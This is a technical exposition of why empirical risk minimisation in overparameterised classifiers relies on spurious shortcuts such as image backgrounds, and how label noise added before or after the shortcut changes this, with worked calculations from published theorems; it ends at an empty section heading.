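# Why empirical risk minimisation fails under spurious correlation in overparameterised models, and how label noise worsens the failure

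## The setting: average training error, shortcuts and wrong labels

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train a classifier, chooses the model with the lowest average error on a set of labelled training examples. It works well when later examples resemble the training examples. It can fail when some feature of the input matches the label in most of the training set but not in later use, because a model that relies on that feature looks accurate until the feature stops matching the label. Researchers call such a match a spurious correlation and the feature a shortcut. Large neural networks can fit every training example, including the exceptions to the shortcut, and still rely on the shortcut. Wrong labels in the training set add to these exceptions.

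The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of open water or forest. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (seabirds such as gulls, and waterfowl such as mallards) or a landbird (any other species). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on forest. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the counts for the 4,795 training images in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*.

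| Image | Training images | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | wrong |

Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, which is 95.0%. The 240 images it gets wrong are all the images in the last two rows of the table.

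This shows up in the test results only when accuracy is computed separately for each combination of bird type and background. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird in the test set evenly between the two backgrounds, so that there would be enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. The background-only classifier is right on half of the test images. But when they report average test accuracy, they weight each combination by its share of the training set, and by that measure the classifier still scores about 95%.

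### Groups, features and perfect fits

Write the training set as n pairs of an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, and let w stand for the weights of the model. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the model does on one example. The average training loss is

R̂(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

and ERM selects the w that makes it smallest. Each example carries the same weight, 1/n, and nothing in the formula refers to backgrounds. The 56 waterbirds on land therefore supply 1.2% of the terms in the average, and a model could get all of them wrong at little cost.

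To see such errors one has to divide the data into groups, one for each combination of true label and spurious feature. The majority groups are those in which the spurious feature agrees with the true label (landbirds on land, waterbirds on water), and the minority groups are those in which it does not. The share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label is the correlation strength, γ, which is 0.95 in Waterbirds. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, judge a model by its worst-group error:

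worst-group error = max over groups g of Pr(the model misclassifies x, given that x belongs to g)

The probability refers to new examples. For the background-only classifier, the worst-group error is 100%, while the weighted average error is 5%. Worst-group accuracy is one minus the worst-group error. Jo and colleagues point out that if the proportions of the groups change but the distribution of examples within each group does not, a model's overall accuracy cannot fall below its worst-group accuracy. This is a good reason to report worst-group accuracy when nobody knows what mix of groups the model will be used on.

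CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious feature. The groups contain 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. About 98% of the men are not blond, but only 24% of the women are blond, so being male predicts non-blond hair while being female does not predict blond hair. A single value of γ therefore describes the dataset poorly, and Jo and colleagues count only blond men as the minority.

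Groups describe the data from outside. What a model has to work with is the input, and Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, split the input into three parts:

x = [x_inv, x_spu, x_nui]

The invariant features, x_inv, have the same relation to the true label in every group and setting. In Waterbirds, these are the bird's shape and plumage. Many papers call them core features. The spurious features, x_spu, such as the background, match the label in most training examples but not reliably elsewhere. The nuisance features, x_nui, are everything else, such as the arrangement of the leaves, the angle of the head and the grain of the image. They are unrelated to the label but differ from one example to the next. This partition is an idealisation of real photographs that makes the mathematics possible.

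A model is overparameterised when it has enough capacity to fit every training label, including wrong ones. Fitting them all exactly is called interpolation. A linear model can interpolate any list of labels, even random ones, if the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples and no input is a weighted sum of the others, because the equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ then always have a solution.

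In the model that Qiao and Low analyse, the nuisance features are high-dimensional random vectors, and any two of these are almost always close to perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's nuisance vector to w therefore changes the model's score on that example and has almost no effect on its score on any other. Memorisation here means fitting a training example through its own nuisance features in this way. It corrects the training error on that image but doesn't help the model classify new images of the same kind.

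An overparameterised model can therefore reach zero training error on Waterbirds in different ways. It can classify by the bird, or it can classify by the background and memorise the 240 exceptions. Both solutions score 100% on the training set, so training accuracy does not distinguish them, but only the first correctly classifies a new photograph of a gull in a forest.

### Which perfect fit training arrives at

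Minimising R̂(w) does not determine which perfect fit the model learns, because all perfect fits do equally well on it. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) makes the general point that some directions that fit the training data generalise well and others do not. The procedure that searches for the weights determines which one is found. This procedure is usually some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

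For linear classifiers there is an exact answer. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), with labels written as +1 and −1. They assumed linearly separable data, meaning that some w gives yᵢ(w·xᵢ) > 0 for every training example. On such data the loss has no minimum. Once w classifies everything correctly, doubling w lowers the loss again, and so the weights grow for as long as training continues. The predictions, however, depend only on the direction of w and not on its length. Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to that of the vector ŵ which solves

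minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

This is the minimum-norm solution, the smallest weights that still classify every training example correctly with a fixed margin. It points the same way as the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This is because example i lies at a distance yᵢ(w·xᵢ)/‖w‖ from the boundary. If the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is 1, the nearest example is 1/‖w‖ away, so minimising ‖w‖ maximises that distance.

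Gradient descent ends up at the maximum-margin classifier because of the tail of the loss. As the weights grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score yᵢ(w·xᵢ), so before long only the examples with the lowest scores, those nearest the boundary, have any noticeable effect. The weights come to point along a combination of these few examples, which is the condition that characterises that classifier.

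Among solutions that fit the training data equally well, training favours those with smaller total weights. Weights used to memorise exceptions count towards that total, just as weights on the bird or the background do, so a large model can end up relying on the shortcut. This preference arises even though neither the norm nor the margin appears in the training objective.

The theorem applies to linear models trained on separable data by gradient descent with a small enough step. Soudry and colleagues stress that a different algorithm, such as the optimiser Adam, can have a different bias. Convergence is also very slow. After t steps the loss has fallen roughly in proportion to 1/t, but for almost every dataset the distance to the maximum-margin direction has shrunk only like 1/log t, so a training run of ordinary length can stop well short of the limit. *Position* (2026), an essay on how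 machine learning should do research, cites an extension to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Many practical networks are not homogeneous, and the maximum-margin result is only a guide to how they behave.

### Noise after the shortcut and noise before it

Real training sets contain wrong labels. In the simplest model, symmetric label noise, each training label flips to the other class with the same probability η, the noise rate, independently of everything else about the example. At η = 0.5 the labels carry no information about the true class. Test labels stay clean because the aim is still to predict the true class. An overparameterised model that interpolates must fit the flipped training labels along with the correct ones.

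That definition doesn't specify whether the spurious feature follows the true label or the recorded one. Papers often ignore the difference, though it changes the problem substantially.

Take noise after the shortcut, the construction that Qiao and Low use in their analysis. The spurious feature is set first and agrees with the true label with probability γ. Label flips come afterwards and take no notice of it. A rule based on the invariant feature, if it identifies the true class perfectly, then matches the recorded label with probability 1 − η. A rule based on the spurious feature matches the recorded label in two cases: the feature was right and the label did not flip, or the feature was wrong and the label did. The probability is

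γ(1 − η) + (1 − γ)η

With γ = 0.95 and η = 0.25, the invariant rule matches 75% of the recorded labels and the spurious rule 72.5%, a gap of 2.5 points compared with 5 without noise. The gap is (1 − γ)(1 − 2η), so it shrinks as either quantity rises but never changes sign while η stays below one half. The background also adds no information once the bird is known, because the recorded label depends only on the true label and a random flip. With unlimited data, using the background would therefore not lower the error that ERM minimises. If a model trained on such data still relies on the background, the explanation must involve the finite training set and the way the model fits it.

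In noise before the shortcut, some labels are flipped first, and the spurious feature then follows the noisy label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced the best-known example, Colored MNIST, which is built from images of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled class 0 and digits 5 to 9 class 1, and each label is then flipped with probability 0.25. Each image is coloured red or green, and the colour matches the noisy label with probability 0.8 in one half of the training data and 0.9 in the other. In the test data the colour matches with probability only 0.1, so a model that predicts from colour will usually be wrong.

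Here γ is the rate at which colour agrees with the recorded label, and it averages 0.85. The digit agrees with the recorded label only 75% of the time, so colour is the better predictor of that label, however much data there is. When digit and colour indicate different classes, the odds that the recorded label matches the colour are γη to (1 − γ)(1 − η), or 0.2125 to 0.1125, nearly two to one. Even a small model that cannot memorise anything would do best by following the colour. The digit, which is the invariant feature, is the better predictor only when η is less than 1 − γ.

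Two variations on Colored MNIST help separate the effects of the features from those of the dataset's construction. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour. It also swaps their roles, making colour the invariant feature and the digit the spurious one, so colour is not inherently spurious. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares the original dataset with one that draws colours at random and then keeps matching pairs of image and colour more often than mismatched ones. Colour and label are still correlated, but the probability of each label given the coloured image is now the same in every setting, unlike in the original. This probability also stays the same across settings when label noise is added after the shortcut.

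The distinction is easy to overlook. Jo and colleagues, for instance, cite the 25% noise in Colored MNIST and the mislabelled birds in Waterbirds together as evidence that standard benchmarks already contain label noise, then flip further labels themselves. Those flips come after the shortcut, since the backgrounds are already in place. The original errors in Waterbirds probably came before it, because Sagawa and colleagues chose each background according to the bird's recorded class. A landbird wrongly listed as a waterbird would usually have been placed on water. An experiment that adds noise to Waterbirds may therefore contain both kinds of error.

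## Theory without label noise: why fitting everything favours the shortcut

Even when every training label is correct, the bias of gradient descent towards small weights can make a large linear classifier rely on the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues proved this in their 2020 paper on overparameterisation. They calculated how much weight a classifier needs to memorise an example, then compared the total weight of classifiers that fit the training set perfectly.

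### The price of memorising one example

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a, also +1 or −1, be the spurious attribute, such as the type of background. In the majority groups a = y, and in the minority groups a = −y. The three parts of the input are now:

- x_inv = y plus Gaussian noise with variance σ²_inv
- x_spu = a plus Gaussian noise with variance σ²_spu
- x_nui = N independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance S/N

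The invariant and spurious features are single numbers, while N determines how much the model can memorise. The variance of each nuisance feature shrinks as N grows, so the squared length of the nuisance vector stays close to S.

The dot product of two different examples' nuisance vectors is a sum of N small terms, which are positive as often as negative, so the terms mostly cancel. Its typical size is S/√N, whereas the dot product of a nuisance vector with itself is about S. The ratio is 1% at N = 10,000 and 0.1% at N = 1,000,000, so for large N the vectors are almost perpendicular.

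Memorising example i means adding α times yᵢ times its nuisance vector to the weights, which raises its score, yᵢ(w·xᵢ), by about αS and leaves all other scores almost unchanged. To raise the score by an amount s, one needs α = s/S, and this adds α²S = s²/S to the squared norm ‖w‖². Since the added vectors are nearly perpendicular, their squared lengths simply add up:

price of memorisation ≈ (1/S) Σᵢ sᵢ²

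Here sᵢ is the part of example i's score that comes from its own nuisance features. The minimum-norm solution has no other nuisance weights, because a component perpendicular to every training example would increase the norm without changing any training score.

### Two ways to fit everything

The minimum-norm problem requires every training example to reach a score of at least 1. Consider first a classifier that ignores the invariant feature, and suppose for simplicity that x_spu equals a exactly. With w_spu = 1, every majority example scores 1 and needs no memorisation. Every minority example scores −1, so its nuisance features have to supply the missing 2, at a price of 4/S. The total is

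‖w‖² ≈ 1 + 4n_min/S

where n_min is the number of minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues allow for a little noise in x_spu by taking w_spu = 1.3125 and raising each minority score by 2.61, which gives about 1.7 + 6.8n_min/S. This is their Proposition 1. The number of majority examples does not appear in it.

A classifier that ignores the spurious feature faces a different bill. If σ_inv = 1, noise pushes x_inv to the wrong side of zero in 15.9% of examples, in the majority and minority groups alike. Increasing w_inv only makes the scores of these examples more negative. Each of them therefore needs more than 1 from its nuisance features, and so

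‖w‖² ≥ 0.159n/S

where n is the size of the whole training set. Proposition 2 makes this rigorous: for any σ_inv of at least 1, the squared norm of every such classifier is at least a constant times n/S.

So the squared norm needed to fit the training set grows with the number of exceptions when the model relies on the shortcut, and with the number of examples when it relies on a noisy invariant feature. The bound of 0.159n/S also understates what the invariant feature requires, because it leaves out the many examples that fall on the right side of zero but score below 1. Their scores must be raised to 1 as well. With the w_inv that minimises the total, the squared norm comes to about 0.46n/S.

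The minimum-norm solution can also mix the two features. The table gives the figures for 10,000 training examples with γ = 0.95 (500 exceptions), S = 1 and σ_inv = 1, assuming that x_spu = a and that the nuisance vectors are exactly perpendicular. The last row comes from minimising the total norm over both feature weights at once.

| Perfect fit | w_inv | w_spu | Squared norm | Test error on the minority |
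|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature only | 0 | 1 | about 2,000 | 100% |
| Invariant feature only | 0.68 | 0 | about 4,600 | 16% |
| Smallest norm of all | 0.47 | 0.84 | about 1,370 | 79% |

The perfect fit with the smallest norm uses the invariant feature, but gives it so little weight that the prediction usually follows the background when the two disagree. The training error is zero in all three rows.

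### Theorem 1 and how far it reaches

Sagawa and colleagues turn this comparison into a theorem that covers every mixture of the two features. It assumes that

- γ is at least 2000/2001, and there are at least 100 minority examples
- σ²_inv is at least 1
- σ²_spu is at most 1/(16 log(100n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples
- S is at most n_maj/360,000

Then for every N above some threshold, with high probability over the draw of the training set, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than random guessing.

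The proof starts from the fact that the minimum-norm solution cannot cost more than the shortcut classifier of Proposition 1. This limits how many majority examples it can memorise. An example that gets at least 0.9 of its score from its nuisance features adds at least 0.81/S to the squared norm, so a budget of about 6.8n_min/S pays for at most 8.4n_min of them. With 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, that is less than 0.5% of the majority. (The condition on S keeps memorisation from becoming so cheap that this limit loses its force.)

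Almost all majority examples must therefore get their scores from the two features. Their average score from these features is w_inv + w_spu, and for so few to fall short, this average must be at least 2.5 times the standard deviation of the scores due to feature noise. In the minority groups, the spurious feature counts against the label, so the average is w_inv − w_spu, which equals 2w_inv − (w_inv + w_spu). When σ_inv is at least 1, 2w_inv is at most two of these standard deviations. The average minority score is then at least half a standard deviation below zero, so the model misclassifies roughly 70% of new minority examples. Small error terms lower the guaranteed fraction to 2/3.

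The theorem assumes an extreme majority share, with at most one exception for every 2,000 examples that fit the shortcut. In Waterbirds, one training image in 20 is an exception, and in CelebA about one in 117 shows a blond man. At the theorem's ratio, the Waterbirds training set would contain two exceptions instead of 240. Because the theorem also requires at least 100 minority examples, it applies only to training sets of at least 200,100 examples.

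The proof also requires an extremely large number of nuisance features, N. Every dot product between two nuisance vectors must be below S/n⁶. These dot products are typically about S/√N, so N must be roughly n¹², which is more than 10⁶³ for the smallest dataset covered.

These numbers reflect loose bounds in the proof more than the strength of the effect. The calculation in the table gives a minority error of 79% at γ = 0.95. In simulations with 3,000 examples and γ = 0.9, Sagawa and colleagues also found that large models failed on the minority.

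The second half of the theorem covers a model with no nuisance features (N = 0). Here Sagawa and colleagues reweight the groups by dividing the loss on each example by its group's share of the training set, so that all four groups count equally. For γ = 2000/2001, σ²_inv = 1 and σ²_spu = 0, the worst-group error of this model falls below 1/4 as the training set grows. After reweighting, the background matches the label only half the time, so it carries no information about the label. The best weights are then w_inv = 2 and w_spu = 0, which give an error of 16% in every group.

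The small model in this comparison is reweighted. Under the same assumptions, ordinary ERM without reweighting, with N = 0 and unlimited data, would converge to w_inv = 2 and w_spu = log 2000, or about 7.6, because those weights give the true odds of each label. It would misclassify 99.7% of the minority. The spurious feature matches the label in 99.95% of the training examples, while the invariant feature identifies it in only 84%, so ordinary ERM favours the shortcut at any model size. Theorem 1 therefore shows that reweighting, which repairs a small model, does not help a sufficiently large one. It does not show that overparameterisation causes ERM to fail.

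### Why reweighting has no effect on a perfect fit

Reweighting examples adds no new constraints to the minimum-norm problem, so the solution does not change. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain this with whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 60 is the same as putting 60 copies of it in the training set. The copies only repeat an existing constraint, so gradient descent still converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. Xu, Ye and Ruan had proved this for any positive weights, and also for nonlinear networks under suitable assumptions about separability.

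The shape of the logistic loss gives another view of the same fact. For a large score s, the loss is close to exp(−s), and multiplying it by a weight c gives

c · exp(−s) = exp(−(s − log c))

Reweighting is thus equivalent to subtracting a constant, log c, from the score. Equalising the groups in Waterbirds gives a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, and log 62 is 4.1. Subtracting 4.1 makes a large difference while scores are around 1 or 2. But on separable data the scores grow without limit, and subtracting 4.1 from a score of 400 makes little difference.

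If this explanation is right, a loss with a different tail should respond to the weights, and Wang and colleagues proved that it does. They replaced the exponential tail with a polynomial one, in which the loss at a large score s falls like 1/sᵅ for some α > 0. Multiplying this loss by c is equivalent to dividing the score by c^(1/α). Unlike a fixed subtraction, a division has the same relative effect however large the score becomes. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent then converges to the direction that minimises

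Σᵢ cᵢ / (yᵢ w·xᵢ)ᵅ

among weight vectors of length 1 that classify every training example correctly. The weights cᵢ remain in the formula, so they influence the final classifier even though it still interpolates.

Wang and colleagues worked out the consequences for class imbalance, a simpler problem than spurious correlation. One class is τ times as common as the other in training, but the two are equally common in testing. Under their assumptions, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8. With α = 1 and a weight of about τ³ on the rare class, the test error tends to zero as the training set grows. The rare class therefore needs a much larger weight than τ, the standard correction.

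So interpolation alone doesn't make reweighting fail. The loss must also have an exponential tail, and training must continue without regularisation for long enough that the tail dominates.

### An invariant feature that is perfect but small

In Theorem 1, the invariant feature predicts the label poorly, so a classifier that relies on it must memorise many training examples. Sagawa and colleagues note that real data need not be like this, since an accurate classifier based on the invariant features might exist but need larger weights. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) analyse such a case in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*.

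In their proof, the invariant feature equals y exactly, so a classifier that uses only this feature makes no errors. The spurious feature equals c·a, where c is a scale factor, set to 5 in their illustration. In the test data, a agrees with y only half the time. Larger features produce larger gradients, so gradient descent learns them faster. The data also include d nuisance features, each Gaussian with variance σ².

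Their Theorem 2.2 concerns a linear model trained by ERM with a small penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², on the size of the weights. The training set grows, λ shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/√n, and γ exceeds 0.501 in training. Training accuracy tends to 100%. What happens on new examples depends on the nuisance features:

- If the nuisance features vanish (σ tends to 0), the prediction equals y with probability tending to 1.
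- If σ stays above zero, d is much larger than log n, and c is much larger than σ√(d/n_maj), the prediction equals a with probability tending to 1.

In the second case, test accuracy is 50% and the model misclassifies every minority example. The two cases have the same labels, correlation and perfect invariant feature. They differ only in whether the inputs contain something the model can use to memorise training examples.

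The price of memorisation explains the difference. Suppose that the two features together give each majority example a score of exactly 1, with the spurious feature contributing p and the invariant feature 1 − p. This takes w_inv = 1 − p and w_spu = p/c. An exception then scores (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p from the features and needs another 2p from its nuisance features. With S = σ²d for the squared length of a nuisance vector and k for the number of exceptions,

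‖w‖² ≈ (1 − p)² + p²/c² + 4kp²/S

This is smallest at p = 1/(1 + 1/c² + 4k/S). The classifier follows the background whenever p is more than one half, which means whenever

1/c² + 4k/S < 1

Without nuisance features, S is zero, so memorisation is impossible and p must be zero. For c = 5, the shortcut takes over once S exceeds roughly four times the number of exceptions.

In this result, training favours the solution with the smallest total norm, which depends only partly on the number of memorised examples. This changes the interpretation of the earlier result, for which Sagawa and colleagues hypothesised that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. Here the invariant classifier memorises none, but its norm is still larger, because the weight that a small feature needs adds more to the norm than a small weight on a large feature plus the memorised exceptions.

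The calculation also shows that the conditions in Theorem 2.2 are too weak for its second case. If d is much larger than log n, any two nuisance vectors are nearly perpendicular, but d can still be far smaller than the number of exceptions, which grows in proportion to n when γ is fixed. A linear model with far fewer weights than exceptions cannot memorise them all, so it could not both follow the background on new examples and reach perfect training accuracy. The second case also needs S to be large compared with k. That condition holds in heavily overparameterised models, so the theorem's main conclusion still applies to the models considered here.

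### How memorising the exceptions removes the training signal

The norm argument identifies the end point of training. Bayat and colleagues also offer an account of how training gets there, based on the gradient of the loss. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model currently assigns to the correct label of example i. Apart from the small weight penalty, each step of gradient descent adds to the weights a multiple of

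Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ

Each example thus influences the weights in proportion to 1 − pᵢ, which measures how far the model still is from fitting it. All examples push w_inv up, since the invariant feature always agrees with the label. Majority examples push w_spu up, while exceptions push it down. Each example also pushes the nuisance weights in the direction of its own nuisance vector.

At the start, all weights are zero and every pᵢ is one half. If γ = 0.9 and c = 5, then w_spu grows four times as fast as w_inv. Its effect on the scores grows 20 times as fast, because the feature it multiplies is five times as large. The majority examples soon have pᵢ close to 1 and contribute little to the gradient. Most of the gradient then comes from the exceptions, which push w_inv up and w_spu down.

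Without nuisance features, this has to continue until the exceptions are classified correctly, which happens only when w_inv exceeds c·w_spu. The model relies on the background early in training, but later training corrects this.

Nuisance features let the model fit the exceptions faster. Together, the k exceptions raise the contribution of the invariant feature at a rate proportional to k, while each exception raises its own score through its nuisance features at a rate proportional to S. If S is much larger than k, the model memorises the exceptions first. Their pᵢ gets close to 1 while w_inv is still small, so the last large gradient on w_inv disappears. In Bayat and colleagues' illustration, with γ = 0.9 and c = 5, the model without nuisance features ends up classifying new minority examples correctly, while the model with them reaches zero training loss but fails on those examples.

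The gradient never becomes exactly zero, and the direction of the weights keeps drifting slowly towards the maximum-margin classifier. The norm calculation shows that this classifier itself follows the background when 1/c² + 4k/S is less than 1, so in that case the drift will not recover the invariant feature.

### What the proofs take for granted

Both theorems concern linear models whose inputs already contain the invariant and spurious features as separate coordinates. A neural network has to learn such features from pixels or words, and how hard they are to learn can matter as much as their size or noise. There are proofs for networks that learn their own features, including one in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), but they need different methods and settings.

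The nuisance features are independent Gaussian numbers, which makes it possible to memorise one example without affecting the others. Real nuisance variation has more structure. Two photographs of the same species in the same pose share much of it, so a weight that memorises one will also change the score of the other. This could help if the two birds have the same label and hurt if they don't. Both norm comparisons add up a separate contribution from each memorised example, and that simple sum would no longer hold.

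Finally, both results describe the limit in which unregularised training continues indefinitely or a weight penalty shrinks to zero. Bayat and colleagues plot the approach to this limit for a logistic regression with two input features. Reweighting some examples initially sends the parameters along a different path from ERM, but the two paths later meet at the maximum-margin classifier. Convergence is so slow that the group weights may still affect a model trained for an ordinary number of steps.

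## Theory with label noise: how correlation strength and noise rate combine

Wrong labels give an overparameterised model more to memorise, whichever feature it relies on. Qiao and Low point out that noise adds slightly less memorisation for a model that relies on the spurious feature than for one that relies on the invariant feature. Their Theorem 4.2 turns this difference into a condition on the correlation strength γ and the noise rate η. When the condition holds, a classifier built on the spurious feature fits the training set with smaller weights than one built on the invariant feature.

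Qiao and Low use the linear setting of the previous section, but they assume that the invariant features separate the two true classes perfectly, whereas Sagawa and colleagues made the invariant feature noisy. A classifier that uses only these features therefore needs to memorise examples only if some labels are flipped. Qiao and Low add the label noise after the shortcut, so whether a label flips does not depend on the background.

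### Counting the exceptions

A classifier based on the invariant feature always predicts the true label. Its prediction differs from the recorded label wherever that label has flipped, so the classifier must memorise nη of the n training examples.

A classifier based on the spurious feature disagrees with two kinds of example. There are n(1 − γ)(1 − η) minority examples with correct labels and nγη majority examples with wrong ones. Together these make

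n(1 − γ + (2γ − 1)η)

A classifier that relies on the shortcut already fits mislabelled minority examples. If the training set labels a waterbird on land as a landbird, a classifier that follows the background also predicts "landbird", which matches the wrong label. The table gives the expected counts for n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, which means ten minority examples.

| Noise rate η | Memorised by the invariant classifier | Memorised by the spurious classifier | Difference |
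|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 402 | 2 |

The spurious classifier has to memorise n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more examples than the invariant classifier. The two classifiers agree on every majority example, so they have to memorise the same ones there. In the minority, the invariant classifier memorises the mislabelled examples and the spurious classifier memorises the correctly labelled ones, so the difference is the number of correct minority labels minus the number of wrong ones.

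Jo and colleagues give each group its own noise rate and study the case in which the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority. The η in the difference between the number of examples each classifier must memorise is then the minority's noise rate, and wrong labels in the majority cancel out. If more than half of the minority labels are wrong, the spurious classifier has fewer examples to memorise than the invariant one.

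This can also happen by chance under uniform noise, because the minority is small. With ten minority examples and η = 0.4, the probability that six or more of them have wrong labels is about 17%.

### From counts to norms

To compare norms, Qiao and Low need to know how much memorising each example adds to the squared norm of the weights. Their Lemma C.1 gives this increase as β²dσ², where d is the number of nuisance features, σ² is the variance of each, and β is the multiple of an example's own nuisance vector that the classifier adds to its weights. Raising an example's score by s takes β = s/S, where S = dσ², so the increase is s²/S, as in the previous section. For fixed s and σ², doubling d halves the necessary β and so divides β² by four, which halves the increase despite the factor of d in the lemma's formula.

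Write C for the average price. The squared norm of each classifier is then approximately the squared norm of the weights on its own feature plus C for every example it memorises. Let D be the squared norm of the invariant classifier's feature weights minus that of the spurious classifier's feature weights. D measures how much norm the shortcut saves on the feature itself. Subtracting one total from the other gives Theorem 4.2: with high probability, the spurious classifier has the smaller norm if

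D ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

The left side is the saving from using the shortcut, and the right side is the extra memorisation it requires. Suppose D is equivalent to memorising six examples. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the condition becomes 6 ≥ 10(1 − 2η), so the shortcut is favoured once η reaches 0.2. With γ = 0.995, there are only five exceptions to the shortcut, so it is favoured even without noise.

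Three limits follow from the formula:

- As γ approaches 1, the right side goes to zero. The spurious feature now predicts the true label perfectly in training, and even the smallest saving on the feature decides between the two.
- As η approaches 0.5, the right side also goes to zero, but for a different reason. The recorded labels no longer carry information about the class, and both classifiers must memorise about half of the training set.
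- As n grows, the right side grows in proportion. If D stays at the price of six examples, doubling n to 2,000 raises the noise rate at which the shortcut wins from 0.2 to 0.35.

The last limit is the reason Qiao and Low give for expecting more data to repair the harm from both causes.

### Unlimited data

Label noise of this kind does no damage when the training set is infinite. Qiao and Low show this in Proposition C.6 for classifiers trained with the cross-entropy loss, which includes the logistic loss. Let f be the probability that the model gives to the true class of some input. A share 1 − η of the copies of this input have the correct label and push f up with a force proportional to 1 − f. The remaining share η push it down with a force proportional to f. The forces balance when

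(1 − η)(1 − f) = ηf

which gives f = 1 − η. At a noise rate of 0.25, the best model is 75% confident in the true class. Since this is more than one half, it still predicts that class every time. The proposition presupposes that the model is flexible enough to represent this solution.

Proposition C.7 also shows that no classifier based on the spurious feature alone can match the recorded labels more often than this model does. The gap in accuracy is (1 − γ)(1 − 2η), as derived earlier from the agreement rates, and Theorem 4.2 contains the same expression multiplied by n. The invariant feature's advantage in accuracy is therefore also its advantage in memorisation, but in a finite training set this advantage can be too small to outweigh D.

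### When the shortcut follows the recorded label

The counts change if label noise is added before the spurious feature is generated, because the feature then matches the recorded label with probability γ, whether or not that label is correct. The invariant classifier must still memorise nη examples, but the spurious classifier must memorise only n(1 − γ). With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the spurious classifier must memorise 10 examples at every noise rate, while the invariant classifier must memorise 100 at η = 0.1 and 400 at η = 0.4.

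The shortcut requires less memorisation whenever η exceeds 1 − γ, here a noise rate above 1%, even if the spurious feature itself is no easier to fit than the core feature. More data does not help, because above the same threshold the spurious feature is also the better predictor of the recorded label, as shown earlier. Colored MNIST is well past this threshold. Of every 1,000 training images, predicting from the digit gives the wrong recorded label for 250, and predicting from the colour does so for 150.

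*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* makes the same distinction for regression with squared loss. The target is a function of the invariant features plus noise, and a second set of features is correlated with the invariant ones. If the second set is independent of the noise, ERM finds the invariant model given enough data. If the second set depends on the noise or on the noisy target, ERM stays biased towards those features however large the training set is.

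Qiao and Low's setting does not subsume the earlier analyses in which the invariant features predict the label imperfectly, although they write that it does and cite *Invariant Risk Minimization* and Sagawa and colleagues among these. The agreement rates derived earlier show that, with noise after the shortcut, the spurious feature never predicts the recorded label better than the invariant features do while η is below one half. In Colored MNIST, however, the colour is the better predictor. Reproducing its 85% agreement with η = 0.25 would require 0.25 + 0.5γ = 0.85, or γ = 1.2, which is not a probability.

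In the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues, the spurious attribute follows the label y itself and predicts it better than the noisy invariant feature does. If we treat the sign of the invariant feature as the true class and y as a noisy record of it, the noise comes before the shortcut. The fit is not exact, because the mismatch between feature and label is also present in the test data.

Theorem 4.2 therefore covers a case that is harder to explain, in which a large model may rely on the shortcut even though the shortcut is the worse predictor.

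### Two extremes and the classifiers between them

The theorem compares a classifier that gives the spurious feature no weight with one that gives the invariant feature no weight. Training can also produce any mixture of the two, and Qiao and Low say in Remark C.3 that a mixture probably has a smaller norm than either. They aim to show that there is at least one classifier ERM would select over the purely invariant one, which is enough to show that training will not converge to the purely invariant classifier.

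That is a weak conclusion, since a classifier can use the background a little and still classify every minority example correctly. Worst-group error depends on whether the spurious feature outweighs the invariant one when they disagree, which the theorem does not cover.

The result also depends on D being positive. Qiao and Low assume that one classifier's invariant part is at least as large as the other's spurious part, because invariant patterns are usually more complex. If the two parts were equal, the condition would fail for every γ below 1 and every η below one half. Qiao and Low suggest that the assumption may be wrong for CelebA, because gender could be harder to recognise than blond hair.

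The proof also uses approximate equalities. It replaces the random numbers of flipped labels with their expected values and assigns the same penalty C to every memorised example. Most importantly, it concludes that more noise favours the shortcut by holding D fixed as η rises. But each classifier's feature weights are fitted to the noisy labels, so D also depends on η. Whether noise helps the shortcut depends on which side of the inequality shrinks faster as η rises.

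### A case with an exact solution

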